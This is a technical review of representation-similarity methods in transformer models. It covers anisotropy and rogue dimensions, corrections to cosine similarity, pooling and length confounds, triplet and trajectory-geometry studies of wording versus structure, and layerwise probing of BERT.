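A cosine similarity means little without a reference point, such as the average similarity between random words. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine similarity between random words from different sentences at each layer of pretrained BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model that is not a transformer. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. It was above 0 in every layer after the input and generally grew with depth. In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, a decoder-only model, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

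The same raw score can therefore have opposite meanings. In Ethayarajh's example, uses of one word in different contexts have an average cosine similarity of 0.95. That makes them nearly identical if random words average 0, but less alike than a random pair if random words average 0.99.

Most of this anisotropy comes from very few numbers in each vector. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term for each dimension, u_i v_i / (|u||v|), so it is easy to see how much each dimension adds. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Their results for pretrained BERT include these layers:

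| Layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension | r² after removing that dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.066 | 16% | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 79% | 0.514 |
| 6 | 0.382 | 79% | 0.343 |
| 9 | 0.380 | 74% | 0.219 |
| 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 0.046 |
| 12 | 0.370 | 69% | 0.213 |

At layer 11, one dimension contributes about 0.45 of the 0.506 average, calculated by multiplying the average by that dimension's share. The other 767 dimensions together contribute about 0.06. At layer 0, all dimensions except the largest contributor also add up to about 0.06, so nearly all of the rise between the two layers comes from a single dimension.

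The r² column is more worrying for anyone who compares pairs. It shows how much of the variation in the cosines the other dimensions can still predict. At layer 11, r² is only 0.046, so the differences between pairs depend almost entirely on one dimension. If that dimension had the same large value in every vector, it would raise all the scores but hardly affect which pairs score highest.

Timkey and van Schijndel call these rogue dimensions. Their values often depend on whether a token is a full stop or the first token in the text. The researchers tested whether the models rely on them by setting individual dimensions to zero and measuring the change in the predicted words. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, another transformer, removing the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch between a dimension's influence on cosine similarity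 and its influence on predictions was milder in BERT.

### The effect of a shared component on the curves

Simple arithmetic shows what a component common to all vectors does to a similarity curve. Take two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of c, and add to both the same component, perpendicular to each of them, with length m. Their dot product grows from c to c + m², and the squared length of each grows from 1 to 1 + m². The new cosine is

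(c + m²) / (1 + m²)

| Length m of the shared component | Unrelated pair, c = 0 | Related pair, c = 0.4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |

If m grows with depth, both kinds of pair appear to become more similar, even though their relationship has not changed. A rising curve for problems with the same equation is therefore not, by itself, evidence of structure. But the related pair has the higher similarity at every value of m, because the formula always gives a higher result for a higher c. So a component that is equally large in every vector cannot change which kind of pair is more similar or the layer at which their curves cross.

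The formula can also be used to correct for the component. Ethayarajh subtracts the random-pair average from each score. In the last row of the table, this gives 0.88 - 0.80 = 0.08, much less than the original 0.4. Subtraction alone therefore makes related pairs look less related as anisotropy increases. Dividing 0.08 by 1 - 0.80 gives exactly 0.4 again.

Timkey and van Schijndel's averages give an idea of the effect's size in BERT. If a shared component accounted for the whole baseline, a pair with a constant underlying cosine of 0.4 would have a measured cosine of 0.44 at layer 0 and 0.70 at layer 11. An increase that large would stand out on a graph, though the averages come from single tokens in a pretrained model and so don't apply directly to Li and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT.

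Their two curves move in opposite directions, however. A growing shared component cannot explain the fall for the similarly worded pairs, and may even have masked part of it. For example, if the similarly worded pairs fell from 0.90 to 0.80 while the baseline rose from 0.10 to 0.50 (invented numbers), the cosine without the shared component would have dropped from 0.89 to 0.60. A shrinking shared component would have lowered both curves, so it cannot explain the rise. The crossing is therefore much better evidence than either curve alone.

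This defence works only if the component is equally large in all the vectors. In the table, a related pair with m = 1 scores 0.70 and an unrelated pair with m = 2 scores 0.80, so an unrelated pair can score higher than a related one if their values of m differ. Later triplet tests compare B and C with the same problem A, which removes only part of this risk because B and C can still differ in m.

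t-SNE is not sensitive to a shared component at all. Euclidean distance depends on the difference between two vectors, and anything they have in common drops out. In BERT's last layer, removing the single most variable dimension leaves Euclidean distances almost unchanged, with an r² of 0.990, whereas removing the largest contributor to cosine similarity gives an r² of 0.213. The maps and the curves can thus disagree about the same layer without either calculation being wrong.

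### Ways to correct cosine similarity

Centring subtracts a layer's average vector from every vector before the cosines are calculated, which removes the constant component they share. The result depends on which texts are averaged. For comparing A with B and C, it is better to average over word problems than over Wikipedia, because this also removes what all word problems have in common, such as numbers and a final question.

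Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that a few highly variable dimensions no longer dominate. The all-but-the-top method removes the average and then the few directions with the most variance, about seven for vectors of 768 numbers. A rank correlation replaces each number in a vector with its rank among the others. It needs no reference texts, and it limits the effect of extreme values because they can only take the top or bottom rank.

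Timkey and van Schijndel tested these methods against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising worked best overall and improved agreement with the ratings in nearly every layer, except in the early layers of BERT. Centring alone was not enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still drove the differences between pairs.

Earlier work found that similarity scores from the last layers of these models agreed poorly with human ratings, which suggested that word meaning fades towards the top. After standardisation, the later layers did about as well as the middle ones or better. Similarly, Ethayarajh found that uses of the same word become less alike with depth, but when Timkey and van Schijndel removed five dimensions, those uses were still clearly more alike than random words at every layer. A few dimensions could also account for part of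 the fall in Li and colleagues' curve for similarly worded problems, so the fall does not show that the upper layers have lost the wording.

The choice of correction can change the conclusion. On the toy layer, the average vector is zero, so centring has no effect and A's cosine stays at 0.98 with B and -0.98 with C. Standardising shrinks the story coordinate to the same size as the equation coordinate, and both cosines become 0. Removing the direction with the most variance deletes the story coordinate, so A's cosine becomes -1 with B and 1 with C. The same four vectors therefore appear grouped by story after centring, by neither after standardising, and by equation after the top direction is removed. If a result about layers holds under only one correction, the researcher needs a reason to treat the removed directions as noise.

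### Pooling and text length

Averaging the token vectors also affects cosine similarity. At layer 0 the effect is easy to estimate by treating each distinct word and punctuation mark as a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and ignoring positions and special tokens. Problems A and B share ten tokens, and their averages have a cosine of about 0.72. A and C share seven, including "12", "5" and "How many", and their cosine is about 0.49. The gap at the start of the curves reflects this difference in the number of shared words.

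Cosine similarity also depends on text length. On the same assumptions, two texts of 13 distinct words each that differ in one word have a cosine of 12/13, or 0.92. For texts of 60 words, it is 0.98. The cosine rises because the word that determines the equation, such as "eats" or "picks", has less weight in the average when the story is longer.

Averaging also magnifies a shared component. Suppose that every token vector has a shared part of length 0.5 and a part of its own of length 1, perpendicular to all the rest. Two random tokens then have a cosine of 0.2. In an average over n tokens, the shared part keeps its length but the individual parts shrink to 1/√n, because they point in different directions. The cosine of two texts with no words in common is

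0.25 / (0.25 + 1/n)

which is 0.79 for texts of 15 tokens and 0.94 for texts of 60. A baseline from random tokens is far too low for averaged vectors. The right one comes from unrelated problems of similar length, pooled in the same way.

If Li and colleagues' same-equation pairs were longer than their similarly worded pairs, a growing shared component would have raised the same-equation curve faster. Punctuation could also skew the comparison. Full stops often have extreme values in the rogue dimensions, so those values affect two problems by a similar amount when the problems have the same number of sentences and words. Problems with nearly the same wording usually have matching counts, but problems that share only an equation may not.

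The average of a text's word vectors is also similar to each of those vectors partly because it includes them. Ethayarajh compared word vectors with the average for their sentence and found that, in all but one layer of BERT, their cosine similarity was more than 0.20 above the random-pair baseline. But even ten mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 1/√10, about 0.32, with their average, so this result is not good evidence that the words of a sentence have become similar to each other.

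Cosine similarity also varies with how common a word is. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports a regression on 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning, in which cosine similarity fell by about 0.01 each time a word's frequency doubled. At that rate, a pair of uses with the same meaning would score about 0.10 lower for a word a thousand times as common. Matching the two sets of problems for word frequency would remove this difference.

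Using a single token instead of an average avoids the dilution, but the result can depend on which token is used. Timkey and van Schijndel report that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, while tokens in other positions average 0.62. Pooling on the first token of such a model would make all problems look nearly the same. Li and colleagues' maps use [CLS] and their curves use averages, so repeating each analysis with the other kind of vector would have been a useful check.

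### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

All these corrections assume that the angles between vectors mean something. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes a case in which they do not, in recommender systems that predict how much a user will like an item from the dot product of two learned vectors.

Suppose a user has the vector (2, 1) and two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, -1). The model's predictions, which are the dot products of the user's vector with each film's, are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Multiplying the films' first coordinates by 3 and dividing the user's by 3 changes the cosine to 0.8. Rescaling the second coordinates this way instead changes the cosine to -0.8. The predictions are the same in all three cases, so they give no reason to prefer one cosine to another.

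Steck and colleagues proved that this freedom exists for one common way of training linear models. Another way, which penalises large values in the user and item vectors separately, gives a unique answer, though not necessarily the one that best reflects meaning. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not prove this.

In response, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) argues that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine similarity itself. If training forces every vector to have length 1, the arbitrary rescaling is impossible. Cosine and Euclidean distance then rank all pairs identically, because the squared distance equals 2(1 - cosine). Normalising the vectors after training does not help, because the arbitrary scaling has already affected their directions. Bouhsine accepts that the criticism holds for deep networks trained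 without this constraint.

BERT's pretraining does not require the angles between its vectors to reflect meaning at any layer. At layer 12, the top layer, the cosines can change without affecting any prediction. The last LayerNorm multiplies each dimension by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. If someone multiplied both by 10 for one dimension, and divided by 10 the weights that BERT's output components apply to that dimension, every prediction would stay the same but the cosines would change. This rescaling does not cancel exactly at lower layers, because the residual connection carries the same vector into another LayerNorm, whose result depends on the relative sizes of the dimensions.

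The contrastive word-problem solvers are a partial exception. Their loss contains cosines, so training optimizes the angles, but only between vectors that enter the loss.

### Properties that distance can miss

Even with a good baseline, a sensible correction and matched texts, similarity shows only what accounts for most of the distance between vectors. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) makes this easier to see by expressing vectors along interpretable axes and treating the cosine as the sum of the similarities along each axis. On the toy layer, the cosine of A and C is the sum of -0.99 for the story and +0.01 for the equation, so the equation hardly affects the total even though it is fully present.

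In real data, ordinary variation would probably hide a contribution of that size. On the toy layer, changing the equation while keeping the story lowers the cosine by 0.02. With 20 pairs in each group and a standard deviation of 0.05 between pairs, the standard error of the difference between the group averages is about 0.016, nearly as large as the drop itself. An experiment the size of Li and colleagues' could easily miss the effect, even though a classifier that used the right coordinate would get every case right.

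A model's output can also depend on a distinction that has become small in the overall geometry of its vectors. Marques and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Scott and others examined words with two senses in three decoder-only models, the largest being Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer together again towards the final layer, while the models' predictions for the two senses continued to diverge.

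## Tests that set wording against structure in later models

Li and colleagues' curves came from two separate sets of word problems, so differences between the sets, such as text length, could have affected the comparison. Some later studies take one text and measure which of two others is closer to it. Others use the same argument written about many topics and in several languages. Most of these later studies use decoder-only models.

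### Paraphrases against texts with the same words

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses a test built from triplets. Each triplet has an anchor text, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that shares most of the anchor's words but means something else. In one triplet, the anchor is "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes". The paraphrase describes individuals close to the table, and the distractor changes "open" to "closed".

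At each layer, the researchers reduced every text to one vector of length 1 and measured Euclidean distances, which is then equivalent to using cosine similarity. The success rate of a layer over N triplets is

SR = (1/N) Σ 1[dist(a, p) < min(dist(a, x), dist(p, x))]

where a is the anchor, p the paraphrase and x the distractor, and 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The anchor and the paraphrase therefore have to be closer to each other than either is to the distractor. If the three distances came in random order, this would happen a third of the time. A rate far below a third means that wording dominates the distances, but a rate near a third could also mean that the layer reflects neither wording nor meaning.

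The triplets came from two collections. CounterFact supplied 125,000 triplets of short factual prompts, such as "Justin Fleming was originally from", with a distractor about another person. SugarCrepe++ supplied 4,752 image captions, whose distractors replace an object, an attribute or a relation, or swap two objects or attributes.

Rizwan and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to follow users' instructions. They also tested two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

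In both the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, shared words caused errors throughout the network, though less often in the later layers. The two versions had nearly the same success rates up to about the middle layers, after which the rate rose faster in the instruction-tuned version. Averaged token vectors generally did better than the last token's vector, especially on CounterFact. On SugarCrepe++, many errors remained even in the upper layers.

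The embedding models were almost perfect on CounterFact, where the distractor names a different person or place. On SugarCrepe++, they did best when the distractor changed the main object of the caption and much worse when it changed only an attribute or a relation. This matters for word problems because A and B mention the same objects but differ in what happens to the apples.

In one test item, the anchor caption is "A child holds a spoon and looks at a cupcake", and the distractor is "A child looks at a spoon and holds a cupcake". The two captions contain the same words. Llama and Gemma bring in word order only through attention, which comes after layer 0, so the captions' averages are identical at layer 0 and success is impossible there. Any success in a higher layer has to come from what the model has computed about who does what to which object.

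However, a paraphrase keeps the anchor's topic as well as its relations. A paraphrase of Problem A would still be about Mia's apples, whereas C is about a tank. Success on these triplets therefore shows that a layer reflects meaning more than exact wording, but it does not show that the layer reflects structure more than topic. C would probably be harder to match with A than a paraphrase would, because C has less in common with A.

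Shared words can also cause errors in methods that rely on these vectors. For each of 500 documents, Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write a text that reused the document's vocabulary but was unrelated to its content. BERTScore, a measure of summary quality that matches token vectors from a BERT-like encoder, scored this text at least as highly as the real summary for 64% of the documents. BARTScore, which instead uses the probability that a model assigns to the text, did so for 20%.

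### The dip in the middle layers

With averaged vectors, the success rate often falls around the middle of the network and then recovers. To find out what those middle layers contain, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to identify each token from its hidden state. The probe transforms the hidden state and picks the token whose input embedding points in the most similar direction. Its accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, dropped to its lowest around the middle, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end.

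They measured meaning with the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a collection of tasks such as finding relevant documents and rating how similar two sentences are. On most types of task, performance improved through the early layers, fell in the middle layers and recovered near the top. Clustering and reranking (reordering a list of candidate documents) did not show this dip. The embedding models mostly levelled off in the middle layers and then improved sharply. The best scores came from the last few layers, though not always the final one.

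The dip in the probe's accuracy at identifying words lies at about 40 to 60% of a model's depth, which would be roughly layers 13 to 19 of 32. Shared words also cause the most errors on the triplets in these layers. The success rate on the triplets depends on how well a layer reflects meaning relative to wording, so it can fall because the layer reflects meaning less well, even if it also reflects wording less well. The errors in the middle layers are therefore weak evidence that wording becomes more important there.

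Part of the dip may come from how the researchers pooled and compared the vectors. The last token's success rate mostly levels off over the same layers instead of falling. Rizwan and colleagues also scaled the vectors to equal length without centring or standardising them, so anisotropy could have contributed. But pooling cannot explain why the token probe, which uses individual hidden states, dips as well. It also cannot explain the dip in another probe, which they trained on two versions of Gemma to identify which sense of a word a text uses.

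Rizwan and colleagues compared the dip with prompt entropy, which is 0 when all the token vectors of a text point the same way and highest when they are equally long and perpendicular. Entropy falls towards the middle layers and rises again towards the output. Skean and others had earlier placed the strongest representations in the low-entropy layers. Rizwan and colleagues found that meaning was weakly encoded in those layers and became easier to separate from wording only after entropy had begun to rise.

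Low entropy does not seem to cause the dip, though. KaLM uses a modified version of Gemma in which every token can draw on the whole text, and it has a similar dip even though its entropy stays roughly constant. Rizwan and colleagues did not intervene on any layer, and they describe their probing results as diagnostic rather than causal.

These models therefore do not shift steadily from encoding words to encoding meaning as depth increases. A researcher who compared only an early, a middle and a late layer of one model could easily conclude that meaning is weakest in the middle and attribute this to shared words, even though the words are also hardest to recover from the middle layers.

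### Story analogies in BERT

In the triplets, the distractor has the advantage of shared words. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) uses a test based on stories, in which neither candidate has such an obvious advantage. Gentner and others had designed its 18 items for experiments with people. Each item has a source story and two target stories, only one of which has the same causal structure as the source.

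In one source story, a school principal raises his own salary but refuses to raise the teachers' pay, and a teacher takes revenge by setting fire to the principal's office. Both target stories are about a sailor who wants a holiday and blows up his captain's cabin. In the true analogy, the captain first announces a holiday for himself alone, and the sailor acts in revenge. In the false analogy, the sailor loses patience and attacks first, and the captain makes his announcement afterwards. The two targets share their characters and most of their events, but the causes differ.

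Inani and colleagues used pretrained BERT-base to turn each story into a single vector, then compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The true analogy was closer to the source story in 14 of 18 items (78%). Random guessing would do at least this well only about 1.5% of the time. People chose correctly in 84.7% of cases.

The two targets still had similar scores in most items, so the right answer usually scored higher by a small margin. This margin was also unrelated to how easy people found the item (r = -0.032). The 78% score is imprecise because there were so few items, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 91%.

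The wording of the stories may explain some of the success. The teacher "became so angry that she decided to take revenge", and the sailor in the true analogy "became so upset that he decided to get revenge". The false analogy has no such phrase. A story that preserves a cause often repeats the words that express it, and a simple count of shared words could detect this repetition. BERT's cosines also did better than two generative models that Inani and colleagues asked to choose between the stories, GPT-4o-mini (70%) and Llama 3.1 8B (65%), which makes it less likely that the items require much causal reasoning. Because each story has only one vector, the result does not show how similarity changes from layer to layer.

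### One argument in many topics and languages

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, varied topic and structure on a much larger scale. They had GPT-5 write 30 logical skeletons, each with 8 to 16 symbolic steps, and then rewrite each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. The first two steps of one skeleton are A → B and B → C. In the weather version, moisture leads to thunderclouds and thunderclouds lead to heavy rain. In the finance version, a high interest coverage ratio means a firm can pay its interest, and a firm that can pay its interest will get a loan.

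These texts are the counterparts of A and C, with a whole argument in place of a single subtraction. Zhou and colleagues gave them to several Qwen models and to Llama 3 8B, and averaged the final layer's token vectors over each step. A text thus becomes a sequence of points y_1, y_2, and so on. They compared three properties of these sequences:

- Position is the point y_t itself.
- Velocity is the move from one step to the next, y_(t+1) - y_t.
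- Curvature is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three successive points.

If u and v are two successive moves, the curvature is

2√(1 - cos(u, v)²) / |y_(t+1) - y_(t-1)|

For the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the two moves are perpendicular and the first and last points are √2 apart, so the curvature is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Three points on a straight line have a curvature of 0.

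Zhou and colleagues used average cosine similarity to compare positions and velocities, and correlation to compare curvatures. These are the results for Qwen3 0.6B. The last column is from a control in which they shuffled the steps of each text before giving it to the model.

| Measure | Same skeleton | Same topic | Same language | Same skeleton, steps shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
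| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The other models gave similar results. For texts with the same skeleton, velocity similarity ranged from 0.15 to 0.19 and curvature similarity from 0.46 to 0.58. Zhou and colleagues conclude that topic and language dominate the positions, while logic governs the movement between them. They regard this as evidence against the "stochastic parrot" view that language models only imitate the form of language.

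Language strongly affects the position scores, but the scores for shared topic and shared logic differ little. The gap between same-topic and same-skeleton texts is 0.04 in this model and between 0.02 and 0.04 in all six. Shared language may also account for much of both scores. About 24% of same-skeleton pairs are in the same language, and the share is nearly the same for same-topic pairs. If same-language pairs average 0.85 and all others average 0, shared language alone adds about 0.20 to each score. That would leave 0.06 for the skeleton and 0.10 for the topic, and there is no score for unrelated texts to compare these with.

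The velocity result is more informative, because shared language could account for only about 0.02 of the 0.17. But topic and language score low partly because of subtraction. If each point is a constant for the text's topic and language plus a part that changes with the step, the constant cancels out of every move.

In the toy layer from earlier sections, a text about apples might pass through (10, 1), (10, -1) and (10, 1), and a text about a tank through (-10, 1), (-10, -1) and (-10, 1). Their positions have a cosine of -0.98 at every step, but their velocities, the moves from one step to the next, are identical and so have a cosine of 1. Velocity can therefore bring out a structural coordinate that barely affects the cosine of the positions. It will also bring out anything else that changes from step to step in the same way in both texts.

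### What texts with the same skeleton have in common

Zhou and colleagues argue that similarities across topics and languages must come from the logic because only the abstract steps stay the same, but their published examples have other features in common. The rules take the form "If ..., then ...", the facts are plain statements, and the conclusions often begin with phrases such as "From [1] and [5]". The German versions have the same bracketed numbers. So two texts with the same skeleton move from rules to facts to conclusions at the same steps, whatever their topic.

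A model that represents a conditional sentence differently from a plain statement would produce similar velocities for these texts. If it does so across four languages, it has abstracted away from vocabulary. But recognising the type of a sentence requires much less than representing which conclusion follows from which premises.

Curvature has a further problem. It depends only on the three distances between successive points, not on their directions, so it cannot register the topic directly. It can easily register repeated phrases. The first five steps of the published example are A → B, B → C, a general rule from H to J, a case of H, and A. Suppose each of these letters contributes one vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others, and each step is the sum of its letters:

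A + B, B + C, H + J, H, A

The three successive curvatures are 0.94, 1.00 and 1.15. They are the same for weather and finance, and in every language, so the correlation between any two versions is 1. These vectors are only counts of the phrases in each step and involve no reasoning. Real sentences are less regular, but the example shows that curvatures can be highly correlated even if a model has not worked out the argument.

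The shuffle control shows that order matters, but it does not rule out these explanations. Shuffling two texts separately means that their rules, facts and repeated phrases no longer occur at the same steps. Similarity that came only from repetition or the order of sentence types, rather than from logical order, would therefore also fall to about zero. Position similarity survives shuffling, which shows that the model still receives much the same content.

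A better control would keep the sentence types but break the argument. For example, "If A, then B", "If B, then C" and "A" support the conclusion C, while "If A, then B", "If D, then C" and "A" do not. The second version repeats one fewer phrase, so the researcher would also need invalid versions that repeat as many phrases as the valid ones. Running the curvature analysis on layer 0 would also show how much of the correlation is present before the first layer processes the text.

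The main limitation is that Zhou and colleagues used only the final layer, so their result cannot show where in the network the similarity arises. Their terms for velocity and curvature, "first order" and "second order", refer to changes along the text, not network depth. They also did not relate their measures to whether a model answers correctly.

### Length and order along a text

The length of a path affects its shape even if nothing else changes. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) studies this effect in the text that models generate while solving problems. Its main measure, directness, is the distance between a path's first and last points divided by the path's total length. A path of n random steps of length 1 in a space with many dimensions ends about √n from its start, so its directness is about 1/√n, or 0.10 after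 100 steps and 0.05 after 400.

Harder problems lead models to write more, which makes their paths look less direct. Gjølbye and colleagues examined 1,500 problems in programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true. To correct for length, they predicted directness from the logarithm of text length and subtracted the prediction. After this correction, harder problems tended to have more direct paths.

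The size of the effect varied by type of problem. In programming, the median correlation between difficulty and corrected directness was 0.41 for models trained specifically for reasoning and -0.04 for similar models without that training. In mathematics the medians were 0.05 and -0.11, and in satisfiability 0.26 and 0.24. These paths run along the generated text at fixed layers, so they also provide little evidence about differences between layers. The results do show that an uncorrected measure can lead to the wrong conclusion about what makes a problem hard.

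*Geometry of Divergence* (2026) describes the same difficulty in multi-turn conversations and tasks. Failed attempts tend to be longer, and a longer path is more curved and spread out whether or not the answer is correct. The study therefore takes one hidden state per turn and compares attempts at the same turn.

Zhou and colleagues' texts differ less in length, with at most 16 steps, but the skeleton still fixes the number of steps and, roughly, the length of each one. In the finance example, the general rule about securities has 17 words and the fact after it has 6. The corresponding steps in the weather example have 15 and 7. Sentence length affects curvature because averages over shorter sentences vary more, which changes the distances between steps. Matching sentence lengths across skeletons would remove this advantage for texts with the same skeleton.

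Another shuffling experiment has a similar limit. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) fits a model of changing latent states to the sentence vectors of a reasoning text and compares its predictions of the next vector with those of a single linear rule. For a Llama 8B model without reasoning training, the latent-state model explained 0.088 more of the variance than the linear rule on one data set, but 0.165 less after the researchers shuffled the recorded vectors. The advantage therefore depends on the order of the sentences, but reasoning is only one reason that coherent text has an order.

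### Paths from layer to layer

A path can also follow one text through the layers of a model. Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, recorded such paths for 150 short prompts in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). They measured curvature as the angle between the change made by one layer and the change made by the next.

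The average angle was 0.71 to 0.83 radians (about 41 to 48 degrees) for prompts that called for reasoning or analogy, and 0.27 to 0.31 radians (about 15 to 18 degrees) for small variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a cat". Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of the computation. They also found that prompts from the same category, such as animals or vehicles, clustered in the middle to late layers.

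This clustering is by topic, not problem structure. It is also hard to compare between layers because the measure is the average distance to other prompts minus the average distance within a category. Unlike the silhouette score, this difference depends on how long a layer's vectors are.

The curvature result needs to be tested with matched prompts. A reasoning prompt and a variation on "cat" differ in vocabulary, grammar and probably length, and the researchers used a single token's vector for single-word concepts but an average for longer prompts. The effects disappeared in controls with shuffled layers, random weights or random category labels, which shows that they depend on training and on the order of the layers. None of these controls separates reasoning from the other differences between the prompts. Comparing A and B would do this much better, since the two problems have nearly the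 same words and length.

Simple measures of this kind work unevenly on ordinary benchmarks. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of the changes between layers (velocity), their curvature and similar quantities could identify correct answers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Velocity did best in Llama, but no measure consistently matched the accuracy of the model's own choices. In Qwen, all the measures were far less accurate than the model's choices. Damirchi and colleagues describe Zhou and colleagues' analysis as largely theoretical and limited to idealised logic.

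They had more success when they trained a small network on the full sequence of changes between layers, including their directions. This network worked better than ordinary probes on new data sets. They attribute this to subtraction, which cancels much of a token's identity because it stays the same between neighbouring layers, as a constant topic cancels in Zhou and colleagues' velocities.

But subtraction can also remove useful information. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) measured both effects on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A method that used only the changes between layers chose the correct answer for 62.2% of the questions, while a linear probe on one middle layer chose it for 68.6%. The changes also contained less information about the answer's wording. When used to reconstruct it, they explained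 only 0.7% of its variance, compared with 8.6% for the last token's hidden state.

The same trade-off probably applies to word problems. If a layer represents A as a subtraction and the next layer keeps that representation, the change between them contains no information about subtraction. A researcher who looked only at changes might place the structure in the layer that first produced it and overlook the later layers that still contain it.

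### Encoders and decoder-only models on scrambled words

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, Elamparithy and colleagues (2025) used problems that give some facts and rules about a person and ask whether a further statement follows. In the ordinary version, Batman is kind and generous, and kind and generous people are helpful. The scrambled version replaces the adjectives with strings such as "a#d}", which removes the adjectives' meaning but keeps the structure of the rules.

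The fine-tuned models were BERT, the decoder-only Qwen3-1.7B, and two encoder-decoder models, BART and Flan-T5. The 40,000 training problems used ordinary words and needed up to seven reasoning steps, while the test problems needed up to eleven. The table shows accuracy and AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a statement that follows higher than one that does not. Guessing gives 0.50.

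| Model | Accuracy, ordinary words | Accuracy, scrambled words | AUROC, ordinary words | AUROC, scrambled words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 71% | 61% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Flan-T5 Base | 76% | 54% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| BART-base | 74% | 55% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73% | 53% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

BERT lost the least accuracy when the words changed, but it still lost ten points, so even its performance depended on more than structure. Unusual strings also break into unfamiliar tokens, which could make the problems harder for reasons unrelated to logic. Decoder-only models can do the task, since GPT-5 got every problem right in both versions without fine-tuning.

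Roy and colleagues then applied Zhou and colleagues' curvature measure to problems that needed 6 to 11 steps. Curvature similarity was highest and most stable in BERT, followed by Flan-T5, BART and Qwen. Roy and colleagues infer that an encoder applies a more consistent operation at each step because every token can draw on the whole text.

The order of the four models exactly matches their AUROC on ordinary words, but not their accuracy on those problems, where BERT came last, or their AUROC on scrambled words, where Qwen tied with BERT. With only four models, which also differ in size and pretraining, the match could be a coincidence. The problems follow a fixed template with special markers for "and", "implies" and the end of a sentence, so similar curvature could again come from the form of the text. "Depth" in this comparison means the number of reasoning steps in a problem, so the ranking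 does not show which of BERT's 12 layers represents the rules.

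## Probing layers for words, grammar and meaning

A probe can detect a property that barely affects the distances between vectors. Most well-known claims about BERT's layers come from probes, including that the lower layers encode wording, the middle layers grammar and the upper layers meaning. Probe results depend heavily on which token's vector the researcher uses and how the probe is scored.

### Training and scoring a probe

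To probe a model for tense, a researcher collects sentences whose tense is known, runs them through the frozen model and stores one vector per sentence from each layer. A separate classifier for each layer then learns to predict the tense from that layer's vectors alone. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies the vector h by a learned matrix A, adds a learned vector b and turns the results into probabilities:

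p(y | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Training changes only A and b. A non-linear probe, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds one or two hidden layers of its own between h and the answer. Researchers score either kind of probe at each layer of the language model, typically by its accuracy on sentences that were not in its training data.

These accuracies need to be compared with random guessing, which gives 50% with two equally common labels and 0.1% with 1,000. Many researchers also probe a copy of the model with random weights, because even an untrained network retains a good deal of information about its input.

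### Ten sentence properties in BERT-base

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) probed the [CLS] vector at each layer of pretrained BERT-base for ten properties from a test collection by Conneau and others. The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of them.

| Layer | Sentence length | Word content | Top constituents | Word order | Tense | Subject number | Odd word |
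|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.9 | 24.9 | 63.6 | 50.3 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 96.2 | 66.5 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 86.6 | 82.0 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 69.8 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 59.0 |
| 6 | 88.4 | 63.5 | 83.3 | 82.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 60.7 |
| 7 | 83.7 | 56.9 | 84.1 | 83.0 | 89.9 | 87.4 | 61.6 |
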